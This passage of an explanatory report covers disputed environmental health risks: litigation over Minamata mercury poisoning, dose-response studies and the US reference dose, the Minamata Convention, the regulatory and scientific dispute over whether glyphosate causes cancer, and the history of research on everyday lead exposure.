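After 1968 the dispute moved to individual patients, who had to apply for official certification to get full compensation. In 1971 the government told examiners to accept applicants who had eaten contaminated fish and had a characteristic symptom, even if it could have had another cause. Applications rose sharply, and in 1977 the government began to require a combination of symptoms. People whose only symptom was numbness, often the mildest cases, no longer qualified.

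By the end of March 2026, officials had certified 2,284 people in Kumamoto and Kagoshima prefectures as Minamata disease patients, according to Jiji Press' *Ceremony Held on 70th Anniv. Of Minamata Disease Recognition* (2026). The Nation's *Ceremony marks 60 yrs since Niigata Minamata Disease recognition* gives 717 for Niigata, out of 2,767 applications. These figures are a poor guide to how many people mercury harmed, because around 10,000 others accepted 2.6 million yen each in a 1995–96 settlement that did not recognise them as patients, and a 2009 law offered 2.1 million yen to people with numbness who had lived in certain areas.

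The Supreme Court held the state and Kumamoto Prefecture liable in 2004. The European Environment Agency's chapter says that the court also declared the 1977 criteria invalid, but they remained in use. In 2013 the court ruled that the combination of symptoms was enough for certification but not always necessary, and that judges should weigh all the evidence in each case.

Judges have since reached very different conclusions. Japan's Ministry of the Environment summarised the table's three damages rulings in *ノーモア・ミナマタ訴訟の各地裁判決について* (2024). The two 2026 cases were about certification.

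| Date | Claimants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Osaka | 128 who had moved away from the Minamata area | All won 2.75 million yen each; the state was liable for 122 of them |
| March 2024, Kumamoto | 144 from the Minamata area | All lost; the court found that 25 had the disease but had sued too late |
| April 2024, Niigata | 47 from the Agano River area | 26 won 4 million yen each, from the company only |
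| March 2026 | 8 from the Agano River area | All won certification |
| April 2026, Fukuoka High Court | 7 from the Minamata area | All lost |

All three damages rulings went to appeal. The Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata reported in *水俣被害者 救済早く* (2026) that the Tokyo High Court was still hearing the Niigata case on 20 October 2026. Opposition members of the upper house had introduced a new relief bill in July.

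Much of the disagreement is about how long after exposure symptoms can appear and how much mercury causes the disease. The government says symptoms normally appear within about a month of exposure and within a year at most. The Kumamoto court allowed about ten years, and the Osaka court accepted that the disease could appear long after exposure ended. The government also says adults do not develop the disease below 50 ppm of mercury in hair. Both district courts that ruled in 2024 thought lower levels might cause it.

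In the April 2026 Courts of Japan ruling against the seven claimants, the judges accepted the 50 ppm threshold. The claimants cited a study in which 57 of 121 certified patients had hair mercury levels between 10 and 50 ppm, but the judges said those measurements might have missed the peak of exposure. They also relied on autopsies of 21 people with numbness in their hands and feet, only two of whom had the brain damage typical of Minamata disease. These were serious objections, but the authorities were partly to blame for the missing measurements because they had dropped the hair survey in 1962.

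### Iraq and the first dose-response figures

Part of the evidence for the 50 ppm threshold came from a poisoning in Iraq. In late 1971 the country imported tens of thousands of tonnes of seed grain coated with a methylmercury fungicide. Much of it arrived after the sowing season, and rural families baked it into bread. The warnings on the sacks were in languages few of the families could read. Some farmers tested the grain on their animals for a few days and saw no harm, but methylmercury usually takes weeks to cause symptoms. Hospitals admitted 6,530 people, of whom 459 died.

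Because so many people had eaten different amounts over a short period, doctors could compare dose with effect. In a 1973 paper in *Science*, Farhan Bakir and colleagues estimated how much methylmercury each patient had in the body. Numbness was no more common than usual up to about 25 milligrams, but became more common as the amount rose above that. Unsteady walking began at around 55 milligrams, slurred speech at 90, deafness at 170 and death at 200.

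These figures describe adults after weeks of heavy exposure, so they may not apply to people who eat slightly contaminated fish for decades. The claimants in Fukuoka also objected that Bakir's team had drawn blood over only about seven weeks and had not followed up with the patients, but the court still found the study credible.

Adults were also the wrong group for setting a safe dose. In 1961 Harada met two brothers at Minamata with identical symptoms. Their mother said that only the older boy had the disease, because the younger had been born that way and had never eaten fish. She suspected that he had absorbed the mercury she ate while pregnant. Harada didn't believe her, because doctors then thought the placenta kept poisons out. But of the 188 children born in the three worst-affected areas between 1955 and 1958, 13 had severe symptoms like those of cerebral palsy, or 6.9 percent, compared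 with at most 0.6 percent nationally. Many of their mothers were only mildly ill.

Researchers later examined 81 Iraqi mothers and their children. The more mercury a mother had in her hair during pregnancy, the more likely her child was to walk or talk late. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cautiously estimated that the added risk became significant at 11 ppm, less than a quarter of the adult threshold. The estimate was rough because mothers had to remember when their children first walked.

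### The Faroe and Seychelles studies

The mass poisonings could not show whether the mercury in ordinary diets harmed children. *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* describes two early studies that suggested it might. Among 234 Cree children in Canada, abnormal reflexes were associated with the mercury in their mothers' hair. A New Zealand study found delayed development in children whose mothers' hair contained 6 ppm of mercury or more. Regulators outside Sweden at first ignored the New Zealand result because it had appeared in a government report, even though reviewers had checked it.

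Two larger studies followed children from birth.

| | Faroe Islands | Seychelles |
|---|---|---|
| **Children** | 1,022 births in 1986–87; 917 examined at age seven | 779 mother-and-child pairs, recruited in 1989–90 |
| **Main source of mercury** | Pilot whale meat | Ocean fish |
| **Mercury in mothers' hair** | About 4 ppm on average | 6.8 ppm on average |
| **Result** | Higher exposure went with poorer cognitive and fine motor performance | No harmful association up to five and a half years |

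*Cohort studies of Faroese children concerning potential adverse health effects* gives the Faroese numbers, and *Our evolved understanding of the human health risks of mercury* gives those for the Seychelles. The Faroese and Seychelles studies were both large and well designed, but their results disagreed. *Relation of Prenatal Methylmercury Exposure from Environmental Sources to Childhood IQ* reports that two expert panels, one convened by the White House and the other by the US National Academy of Sciences, could not say for certain why.

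Diet is one possible explanation. Whale meat also contains organochlorines, persistent industrial chemicals such as PCBs, which might have caused some of the damage in the Faroes. People in the Seychelles ate about 57 kilograms of fish a year each, and nutrients in the fish may have helped their children's brains enough to hide a small effect of mercury. This would fit the finding that some of the more exposed children there did better on tests. A Faroese mother who ate a large whale dinner may also have exposed her baby to a short peak in mercury that an average would not reveal. The researchers in the two places also used different tests at different ages, and the Faroese tests were better at detecting narrow problems with language or memory.

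The results may conflict less than they appear to. Axelrad and colleagues combined the Faroese, Seychelles and New Zealand data in 2007 and estimated that a child loses 0.18 IQ points for each ppm of mercury in the mother's hair. At 10 ppm that is less than two points, which one study could easily miss.

### The US reference dose

A reference dose is regulators' estimate of the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. The EPA first set one for methylmercury in 1985, at 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, based on numbness in Iraqi adults. In 1995 it lowered the figure to 0.1, using data on Iraqi children instead. It kept 0.1 in 2001, after the National Academy panel had recommended relying on the Faroese study.

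The 2001 calculation started from a score so low that only 5 percent of unexposed children would fall below it. The panel estimated how much mercury in umbilical cord blood would double that share to 10 percent, and took the cautious end of the estimate, 58 micrograms per litre. The EPA then worked back to the mother's diet. When her mercury level is steady, she absorbs as much each day as her body clears. If she has 5 litres of blood and 1.4 percent of the mercury in it is cleared daily, her blood loses 58 × 5 × 0.014, or about 4 micrograms, a day. Blood holds 5.9 percent of what she absorbs, and she absorbs 95 percent of what she eats, so she must eat about 72 micrograms a day. For a woman of 67 kilograms, this comes to 1.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day.

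The EPA divided that by ten to allow for differences between people and gaps in the evidence, which gave a limit of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. A 60-kilogram woman would reach it with 42 micrograms a week, roughly the amount in one 120-gram serving of albacore tuna.

The reference dose is not a strict threshold. A woman who takes in twice the limit is still well below the level the EPA started from, and nobody has shown that a woman who stays under the limit runs no risk. Choosing the Faroese study over the Seychelles one was also a cautious choice. This caution has a drawback, because a pregnant woman who gives up fish altogether loses nutrients that her baby needs. Advice to eat fish with little mercury, such as sardines, largely avoids the problem, but it leaves consumers to work around pollution that somebody else released. Limiting the pollution itself took longer,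 and in the United States the rules for power plants reached the Supreme Court.

### The Minamata Convention

Two patients from Minamata appeared at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. Governments did not begin negotiating a mercury treaty until 2010. Japan proposed naming it after Minamata, and Harada responded that Japan should also tell the world about the problems it had not solved there.

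The Minamata Convention came into force in 2017 and now has 153 parties. It forbids new mercury mines and gives existing ones up to 15 years to close. It banned the use of mercury catalysts to make acetaldehyde from 2018, fifty years after Chisso stopped using them. From 2020 it also banned the manufacture and trade of many mercury products, including most batteries and thermometers. It requires coal-fired power stations to control their mercury emissions but not to eliminate them.

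Countries could register for five-year extensions to the deadlines. The treaty also exempts some military and research uses, religious and traditional practices, and vaccines preserved with the mercury compound thimerosal.

The Minamata Convention originally required countries only to reduce their use of dental amalgam, the mixture of mercury and silver in many fillings. In November 2025 its parties agreed to phase amalgam out by 2034. The Council of the European Union's *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)* (2025) records an exception for cases where a dentist considers it necessary. FDI World Dental Federation's *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025) credits the profession's lobbying for that exception and for a deadline of 2034 instead of 2030.

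Substitutes for dental amalgam made the agreement easier to reach. About 50 countries, including every EU member, had already phased amalgam out, according to Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025), though the United States still allows it. Amalgam fillings release small amounts of mercury vapour rather than methylmercury, and much of the case against them concerns pollution from clinics and crematoria. The parties next meet in June 2027.

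Small-scale gold mining is a much larger source. Miners mix mercury into crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, and then heat the lump until the mercury boils away. They and their families breathe the vapour, and some of the rest ends up in fish as methylmercury. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the practice released about 840 tonnes of mercury into the air in 2015, more than a third of all emissions from human activity. Mercury is cheap and quick to use, and millions of poor people depend on this work. The convention requires countries where the practice is widespread to draw up plans to reduce mercury use and, "where feasible", eliminate it, but sets no deadline.

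## Glyphosate: a widely used herbicide whose long-term risk is disputed

After Bayway and Minamata, doctors knew that lead and methylmercury could damage the human brain, and later researchers mainly had to find out how small a dose could cause harm. There is no group of people whose illness everyone attributes to glyphosate. Companies have sold it since 1974, and the case against it rests on tumours in rodents, damage to cells in laboratories and small differences in cancer rates among farmers. Governments that still allow it may be repeating the mistake American officials made with leaded petrol in 1926, or they may be right to keep a useful weedkiller on sale.

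### How glyphosate works and why farmers use so much of it

Chemists first made glyphosate in 1950 as a possible medicine and discovered only in 1970 that it killed plants, according to *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), a volume from the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to make three amino acids. Without these amino acids, a sprayed plant cannot build proteins and dies within a week or two. Animals don't have the enzyme and get these amino acids from food.

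Glyphosate is not very poisonous in a single dose. Killing half of a group of rats takes roughly 5 grams per kilogram of body weight, more than it takes with table salt. People have died after drinking the concentrated product, usually on purpose, but the detergents mixed into it probably caused much of the harm. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) classifies glyphosate as causing serious eye damage and as toxic to aquatic life.

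Glyphosate kills weeds by blocking an enzyme that people lack. This doesn't rule out cancer, because a chemical can damage DNA in a way unrelated to how it kills weeds, though defenders of glyphosate sometimes suggest that it can't harm people without the enzyme.

Farmers used glyphosate sparingly for its first two decades because it killed crops as well as weeds. In 1996 seed companies introduced soybeans, and later maize and cotton, with a bacterial version of the enzyme glyphosate targets. Glyphosate doesn't block this version, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop. Worldwide farm use rose from 51 million kilograms in 1995 to 747 million in 2014, according to *Potential Role of Glyphosate, Glyphosate-Based Herbicides, and AMPA in Breast Cancer Development*. Cheap generic versions, sold after the patents expired, also contributed to the rise, as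 did the spread of "no-till" farming, in which farmers kill weeds with herbicide instead of ploughing.

If glyphosate causes a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, the effects of heavy use would only have begun to appear around 2016. Most of the human studies cover people who started spraying before heavy use began.

People who spray glyphosate take in much more of it than people who only eat it. IARC's volume describes a study of 48 American farmers whose urine contained an average of 3.2 micrograms of glyphosate per litre on the day they sprayed. The highest level was 233 among the farmers and 3 among their spouses. But another American study found no significant difference between farm families and their non-farming neighbours, most of whom also had some glyphosate in their urine. Researchers can therefore compare people with heavy and light exposure, but will struggle to find people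 with none.

### Why the cancer agency and the regulators disagree

In March 2015 a group of experts convened by IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). Some news reports wrongly say "possibly", which is the weaker Group 2B. The experts judged the evidence from animals "sufficient" and the evidence from people "limited". IARC uses "limited" to mean that a causal link is credible but that chance or bias could also explain the results. The experts also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and put cells under chemical stress.

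The main regulators reached a different view.

| Body | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **IARC, 2015** | Can glyphosate cause cancer under any conditions? | Probably |
| **US EPA, 2017** | Does it pose a cancer risk at the exposures people have? | Not likely; now under revision |
| **ECHA, 2022 and 2026** | Does glyphosate itself meet the EU's legal criteria for a carcinogen? | No |
| **European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2023** | Are the uses proposed in the EU safe? | No critical concerns |

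The usual explanation for the disagreement, given in EPA's *Glyphosate*, is that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so glyphosate is in Group 2A with red meat, and Group 1 includes both tobacco and bacon. On this view both sides could be right, because glyphosate could be capable of causing cancer but unlikely to do so at the levels people encounter.

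This can't be the whole explanation, because ECHA also assesses hazard. According to ECHA (2022), the agency's committee reviewed the evidence widely and concluded that glyphosate did not warrant classification as a carcinogen. IARC and ECHA asked nearly the same question and gave different answers, so they must have used different evidence or judged it differently.

IARC and the regulators used different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies, whereas regulators also receive the studies that companies must submit to get a pesticide approved. In a reply republished by Grain SA (2019), a South African farmers' organisation, EPA said it had used 15 animal cancer studies and IARC only 8. ECHA's committee had access to the companies' original reports when it first considered glyphosate in 2017, according to yumda's *Glyphosate not classified as a carcinogen by ECHA*.

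Manufacturers commissioned most of the additional studies, and outsiders could not check them for many years, so having more data did not necessarily make for a better decision. Some of the published literature was also suspect. In 2025 a journal retracted a much-cited safety review that Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, had apparently ghostwritten. EPA says it did not rely on that review.

In an early mouse study of glyphosate, kidney tumours were found in three of the 50 male mice on the highest dose, one on the middle dose, and none on the low dose or in the untreated group. Partly for this reason, EPA rated glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985. A pathologist working for Monsanto then re-examined the slides and reported a tumour in one of the untreated mice. EPA's own pathologists were not convinced, but the agency's advisers considered the result ambiguous in any case, and in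 1991 EPA decided that there was evidence glyphosate did *not* cause cancer. That was a large change to base on so few tumours, although the original rating had depended on them too.

Scientists still disagree about what the full set of animal studies shows. Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, reviewed 14 long-term rodent studies and found no cause for concern. Saltmiras worked for Monsanto, and the paper's listed affiliations included an industry task force. Portier, in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, identified 21 studies, reanalysed the 13 that had enough detail, and concluded that glyphosate causes tumours in rodents. Portier had advised IARC's experts and has been a paid witness for people suing Monsanto.

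Researchers look for tumours in dozens of organs. If they test 40 kinds of tumour at the usual 5 percent level, they should expect about two "significant" increases even if the chemical does nothing. Greim and the regulators attribute the scattered increases mostly to chance. Portier replies that some of the same tumours recur in animals of the same strain and sex, which chance would not easily produce. Recurrence is the right thing to look for, but his result depends on which studies he pools and which untreated animals he uses for comparison.

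Another difference concerns what farmers spray. Roundup contains surfactants, detergent-like chemicals that help glyphosate get into leaves, but companies' cancer tests have mostly used pure glyphosate. ATSDR cautions that those tests may not reflect the effects on people who apply the mixture, although they are relevant to people who eat residues. IARC gave weight to studies of the mixtures. The EU banned one common surfactant, polyethoxylated tallow amine, from glyphosate products in 2016. If a surfactant were found to cause the harm, regulators could order companies to replace it and leave glyphosate on sale.

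### Studies of farmers

Most of the research in humans concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of cancers of the immune system. The largest study is the Agricultural Health Study. Between 1993 and 1997, researchers enrolled more than 57,000 licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina, asked them what they sprayed, and then tracked who developed cancer. This design avoids a common bias, because the applicators answered before anyone knew who would become ill.

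In an early analysis, *Cancer Incidence among Glyphosate-Exposed Pesticide Applicators in the Agricultural Health Study*, De Roos, Blair and colleagues (2004) found no link between glyphosate and most cancers. Their results did suggest a link with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In *Glyphosate Results Revisited*, De Roos, Svec and colleagues (2005) said this should be followed up as more cases occurred. When Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues published a longer follow-up in 2018, the apparent link with myeloma had faded.

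Andreotti's team analysed 54,251 applicators, 83 percent of whom had used glyphosate. They multiplied each person's days of use by a score for the intensity of their exposure, based on equipment and protective clothing, and then calculated relative risks. A relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so 1 means no difference. For non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the relative risk in the most heavily exposed quarter of users was 0.87, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.20, so the data were consistent with anything from a 36 percent reduction in risk to a 20 percent increase.

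For acute myeloid leukaemia, a rarer cancer, the relative risk in the top quarter of exposure was 2.44, but there were few cases, so the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 6.32. A doubling of the risk would be serious, but this result is too uncertain to confirm or dismiss it.

The study's main weakness is its exposure data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Glyphosate-Based Herbicide Exposure* notes that only 63 percent of the applicators completed the follow-up interview about five years later. Glyphosate use was rising fastest during those years. The researchers estimated the missing answers from those of similar people. If these estimates put many heavy users in the light-use group and many light users in the heavy-use group, the two groups would look more alike than they were, and a real effect could appear smaller or not show up at all.

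The main evidence on the other side comes from case-control studies. Researchers find people who already have lymphoma, choose similar people who don't, and ask both groups about past spraying. This lets researchers collect cases of a rare disease quickly, but people with cancer may search their memories harder for a cause than healthy people do.

Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined five case-control studies with the 2018 results in *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (2019). They used the highest exposure group from each study that reported one, reasoning that any effect of glyphosate would be clearest there. The combined relative risk was 1.41, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.75. About 2 in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma at some point, so if the estimate is right and glyphosate is the cause, the figure for heavy users would be nearly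 3 in 100.

The result depends heavily on which estimate Zhang's team took from the Agricultural Health Study. They used 1.12 rather than 0.87. Andreotti's team had obtained the higher figure by counting only exposure at least 20 years before the cancer. A good argument for this choice is that last year's spraying is unlikely to have caused this year's tumour, but it leaves out nearly all use after tolerant crops arrived. Another meta-analysis, by Paolo Boffetta and colleagues, found no increase in risk. Zhang and two of her co-authors had sat on a panel of outside scientists that advised the EPA on glyphosate in 2016, and that panel was also divided.

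The Agricultural Health Study's main result had an upper limit of a 20 percent increase in lymphoma risk, so a 41 percent increase is unlikely if the study's exposure records are reliable. Readers who doubt those records have to rely more on studies based on patients' memories. Neither kind of study offers much evidence that residues in food cause lymphoma, because nearly all the participants were exposed through spraying.

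### The 2025 rat study

In June 2025 a team led by the Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Bologna, published a study of more than 1,000 rats. The team gave the rats glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers in drinking water, starting before birth and continuing for two years. The daily doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

EU regulators had treated 50 milligrams as a dose that did no harm in animals. They had set the acceptable daily intake at 0.5 milligrams, a hundredth of that dose, to allow for differences between species and between people. Tumours at these doses would therefore mean that the limit protected people much less than regulators had thought.

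The team reported increases in several kinds of tumour. According to EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*, these included leukaemia and appeared even at the lowest dose. The study had advantages over the older company studies because it included exposure in the womb and tested the products people buy. But *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), a blog post by an epidemiologist, calls the increases inconsistent and says most occurred at the highest dose.

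That dose is far above what anyone eats. A 75-kilogram adult would need 3,750 milligrams a day, the amount in 125 kilograms of oats at the US legal limit for glyphosate. (Health Nerd's figure of 37.5 kilograms of rice is about a thousand times too low, because the US limit for rice is much lower.) The lowest dose is more realistic, because 1.25 kilograms of the same oats would supply it, although most oats contain far less than the limit. The dispute about food is therefore largely about whether glyphosate caused the tumours at the lowest dose, which are also the hardest to distinguish from chance.

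The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to examine the study within weeks. BfR, the German government's risk institute, said in *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025) that the study needed detailed analysis. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, claimed that the study's methods were flawed. According to EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*, EU officials insisted on seeing the raw data, a fair demand that critics had long made about the companies' studies. The institute that ran the study supplied the data. Minutes published as EFSA (2026) show that the agencies asked where it had bought the weedkillers and what was in them, then sent more questions in February 2026.

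On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee decided that the study did not change its conclusion. Henderson (2026) reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the committee's full reasons would follow within a few months. Until they appear, outsiders can't tell whether the committee found errors in the study or thought the older studies outweighed it.

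### The three National Institutes of Health reviews

The newest evidence is three papers that the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, posted online in November 2026. One reviews the animal studies, another the human studies, and the third combines the two. None of the papers contains new experiments or has been peer reviewed yet.

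The human review found a "positive association" between glyphosate weedkillers and cancers of the blood and lymph system (quoted in Gillam, 2026, *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*). In the same passage, quoted more fully by Health Nerd, the reviewers add that different studies pointed to different types of lymphoma, so "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". The animal review found that glyphosate was associated with cancer in rodents. According to the summary paper, glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but the effects were generally small and other studies did not always reproduce them.

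Both sides have cited the papers as support. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group that campaigns against pesticides, says the papers' findings mirrored IARC's. That overstates the similarity, because the papers did not rate the strength of the evidence, which IARC does. The NIEHS team had planned to do so but, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*, dropped this step when it decided to write the reviews up for journals. The papers' "may be" is also weaker than IARC's "probably".

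Health Nerd goes too far in the other direction by calling the lymphoma evidence "very solidly null". He points out that the two studies the reviewers rated most highly, one of them the Agricultural Health Study, showed no association. But a confidence interval that includes 1 means only that the data are compatible with no effect. Lymphoma is uncommon and the exposure records are rough, so a study could easily miss a modest increase in risk.

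Politics may have influenced the timing of the reviews, and both sides of the argument have allies in the same administration. The health department requested the reviews in late 2025, and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had argued for years that glyphosate was dangerous. In February 2026, President Trump signed an order to promote glyphosate and called it critical to national security (Borst, 2026, *MAHA sets target in glyphosate fight*). The reviewers' cautious wording is some reassurance that they didn't simply write what Kennedy wanted.

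### What the US and the EU now allow

The EPA last completed a full review of glyphosate in 1993. It began the current one in 2009, and in February 2020 issued an interim decision that glyphosate posed no risk to human health when people followed the label. Farmworker and environmental groups challenged the decision in court.

In June 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck down the health part of the decision. The judges found that EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer, and that it had called glyphosate "not likely" to be carcinogenic while also saying it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma. They did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. EPA withdrew the rest of the decision that September, but the products stayed on the market (EPA, 2022).

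EPA is now rewriting its assessment. In August 2026 it published a list of the studies it had found and asked the public for others. On 22 September it signed an agreement with the health department to share data and fill gaps in the research, including the effects of surfactants and farmworkers' exposure. According to Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, the agreement gives neither agency new powers, and EPA alone still decides whether companies can sell a pesticide. EPA (2026) promised the new health assessment for late 2026, though Neeley reported that it was due early in 2027. As of 5 December 2026, EPA had not published it.

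On 20 November 2026, a Missouri court approved a $7.25 billion settlement to compensate Roundup users with lymphoma, after the Supreme Court had ruled in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on when such people can sue. The settlement doesn't resolve the scientific dispute over glyphosate's long-term risk, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of trials. Bayer gave that reason for an earlier settlement (Aidala, 2026, *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement*).

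In 2023 the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate until December 2033. The conditions include a ban on spraying crops just before harvest to dry them out, a practice that leaves residues in grain. The Commission has said it will amend or withdraw the approval if glyphosate no longer meets its safety standards.

Whether governments have been slow to respond depends partly on whose risk is considered. For people exposed only through residues in food, the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer is weak, and the decision not to ban it looks defensible unless the lowest-dose results from Bologna are confirmed. For people who spray it for decades, a small or moderate increase in lymphoma remains possible. Governments can reduce that exposure without settling the cancer dispute, because gloves, closed mixing equipment and less harmful surfactants cost much less than giving up the herbicide.

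EPA has spent 17 years reviewing glyphosate and still has no valid conclusion about its effects on health. The delay has left users and manufacturers in needless doubt if glyphosate is harmless, while millions of people have continued to use a harmful product if it isn't. Scientists who met in Seattle in 2026 blamed part of the delay on commercial influence over government agencies, according to the University of Washington's *Global scientists say regulators must address glyphosate's strong links to health harms*. But a disputed risk of this size would take time to assess even without such influence.

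### Wildlife and the replacement herbicides

The evidence that glyphosate harms ecosystems is less disputed than the evidence that it causes cancer. A chemical that kills nearly all plants also removes food and shelter for animals. For example, farmers use glyphosate to kill milkweed, the only food of monarch butterfly caterpillars. EPA concluded in 2021 that glyphosate was "likely to adversely affect" 93 percent of the endangered and threatened species on the US list, mostly through its effects on plants. That phrase can mean harm to a single animal or plant, so the figure overstates the danger to any one species. Repeated spraying has also bred weeds that glyphosate no longer kills, so farmers have had to add other herbicides.

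Some of those alternatives may be worse for people. Paraquat kills weeds quickly, but one mouthful can kill a person, and researchers have linked long-term exposure to Parkinson's disease. The EU has not allowed its use since 2007, but American farmers still spray it on soybeans, maize and cotton. In January 2026, the EPA announced a new review of paraquat's safety (Borst, 2026, *EPA to review Parkinson's-linked pesticide*). IARC classifies 2,4-D, another common alternative, as "possibly carcinogenic".

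Bayer has already made such a substitution in its products for American gardeners. It began removing glyphosate from them in 2023 to limit future lawsuits, and some of the Roundup now on sale contains diquat, a chemical relative of paraquat that is considerably more poisonous than glyphosate if swallowed. Farmers could plough instead, but ploughing burns more fuel and lets more soil wash away. A ban would therefore protect health only if farmers replaced glyphosate with something safer. If they switched to a more harmful herbicide, the people spraying it would be the first to notice the harm.

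## Why small harms spread over many people are hard to detect

Scientists have argued about glyphosate and cancer for forty years, and for much of the twentieth century the evidence about everyday exposure to lead looked no clearer. Leaded petrol had been on sale for more than fifty years when Herbert Needleman's team published good evidence, in 1979, that lead was lowering the IQ of children who had no symptoms. The manufacturers' control of research explains some of the delay, but a loss of a few IQ points per child is hard for even competent and honest researchers to detect.

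### Everybody had lead in them

The obvious way to test a substance for harm is to compare people who take it in with people who don't. Robert Kehoe tried this at Dayton, but his "unexposed" men had other jobs in the same plant, and they had lead in them too. He concluded that lead was naturally present in everyone and so could not be doing them much harm. Needleman and Gee describe how David Edsall and Yandell Henderson objected in 1925 that anyone at the plant might have breathed the fumes.

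Kehoe eventually accepted the point and looked for people who lived far from any industry. He tested villagers' food, utensils and excreta in a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. This was a much better comparison, but a place with no factories can still have plenty of lead, for example from lead-glazed pottery, which releases it into food. Kehoe took the villagers' lead to be natural and relied on this result for the rest of his career.

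Kehoe also ran experiments for decades in which volunteers swallowed lead every day or breathed it in a chamber. He found that their bodies got rid of much of the lead, and he argued that nobody fell ill until blood lead reached about 80 µg/dL, well above most people's level. A threshold of roughly that size was defensible for the illness he had in mind, which involved colic, anaemia and paralysed wrists. But he studied grown men and looked for visible sickness, so his results could not show whether less lead made a child slower to learn.

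When a whole population takes in a poison, even a well-run study can miss its effects. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated this in 1985 by imagining that everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers would see that some people got lung cancer and others didn't, but because both groups smoked the same amount, they would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

### Typical and natural lead

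Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead contamination by accident. He was using lead in minerals to work out the age of the Earth, which he put at 4.5 billion years, and stray lead kept spoiling his samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, but he also wanted to know where the lead was coming from.

In a 1965 paper he argued that scientists had been using the word "normal" for two different things. A "typical" level of lead is whatever people happen to have now, and a "natural" level is what they would have had if nobody had ever mined or burned the metal. Kehoe had measured typical levels in Dayton and in Mexico and had treated them as natural. (Kehoe refereed the paper and recommended publishing it, because he expected others to demolish it.)

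In 1965, Patterson still had to estimate the natural level of lead. Better evidence came from Greenland, where each year's layer of snow preserves a record of the air. His team's measurements of the ice, published in 1969, showed lead rising steeply in the industrial era, and fastest after about 1940. Patterson also studied ancient mummies and tuna from deep in the Pacific. Needleman and Gee report that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Greek and Roman smelting had already raised the lead in Greenland's ice to four times its natural level.

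At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe correctly testified that people had always absorbed lead, but he did not say how much. A week later, Patterson told the senators that natural processes moved only about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year. By 1973, American cars alone were emitting twenty times that amount.

Patterson had shown that everyday exposure to lead was unnatural, but he had not shown that it was harmful. He believed lead's effects formed a continuum, with classical poisoning at one extreme, but had no measurements of children to prove it.

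### An injury that looks like ordinary variation

Some slow injuries are easy to trace. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had almost never seen in women their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy young women. The cancers had taken well over a decade to appear, but eight patients were enough to reveal the link to DES because so little else caused the disease.

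A low dose of lead lowers IQ scores, which already vary a great deal, rather than causing a rare disease. Psychologists scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If lead lowered every child's score by five points, the new average of 95 would still be an ordinary score, but many more children would have very low scores and far fewer would have very high ones.

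| | Average IQ 100 | Average IQ 95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Children below 70** | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| **Children above 130** | 2.3% | 1.0% |

If the average IQ of a million children fell from 100 to 95, about 25,000 more of them would score below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below 100 but only 1.67 below 95, and the bell curve rises steeply between those points. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, give the increase as 57 percent, but on a bell curve the number of children below 70 more than doubles. The calculation assumes that every child loses the same number of points, which is probably not quite true.

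Those 25,000 children would be easy to overlook. A teacher who meets a girl with an IQ of 68 cannot know that she would otherwise have scored 73. National averages don't help much either, because test publishers periodically rescale their tests to bring the average back to 100. When James Flynn allowed for this in 1984, he found that Americans' scores had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, while leaded petrol was spreading. With a rise that large, a five-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

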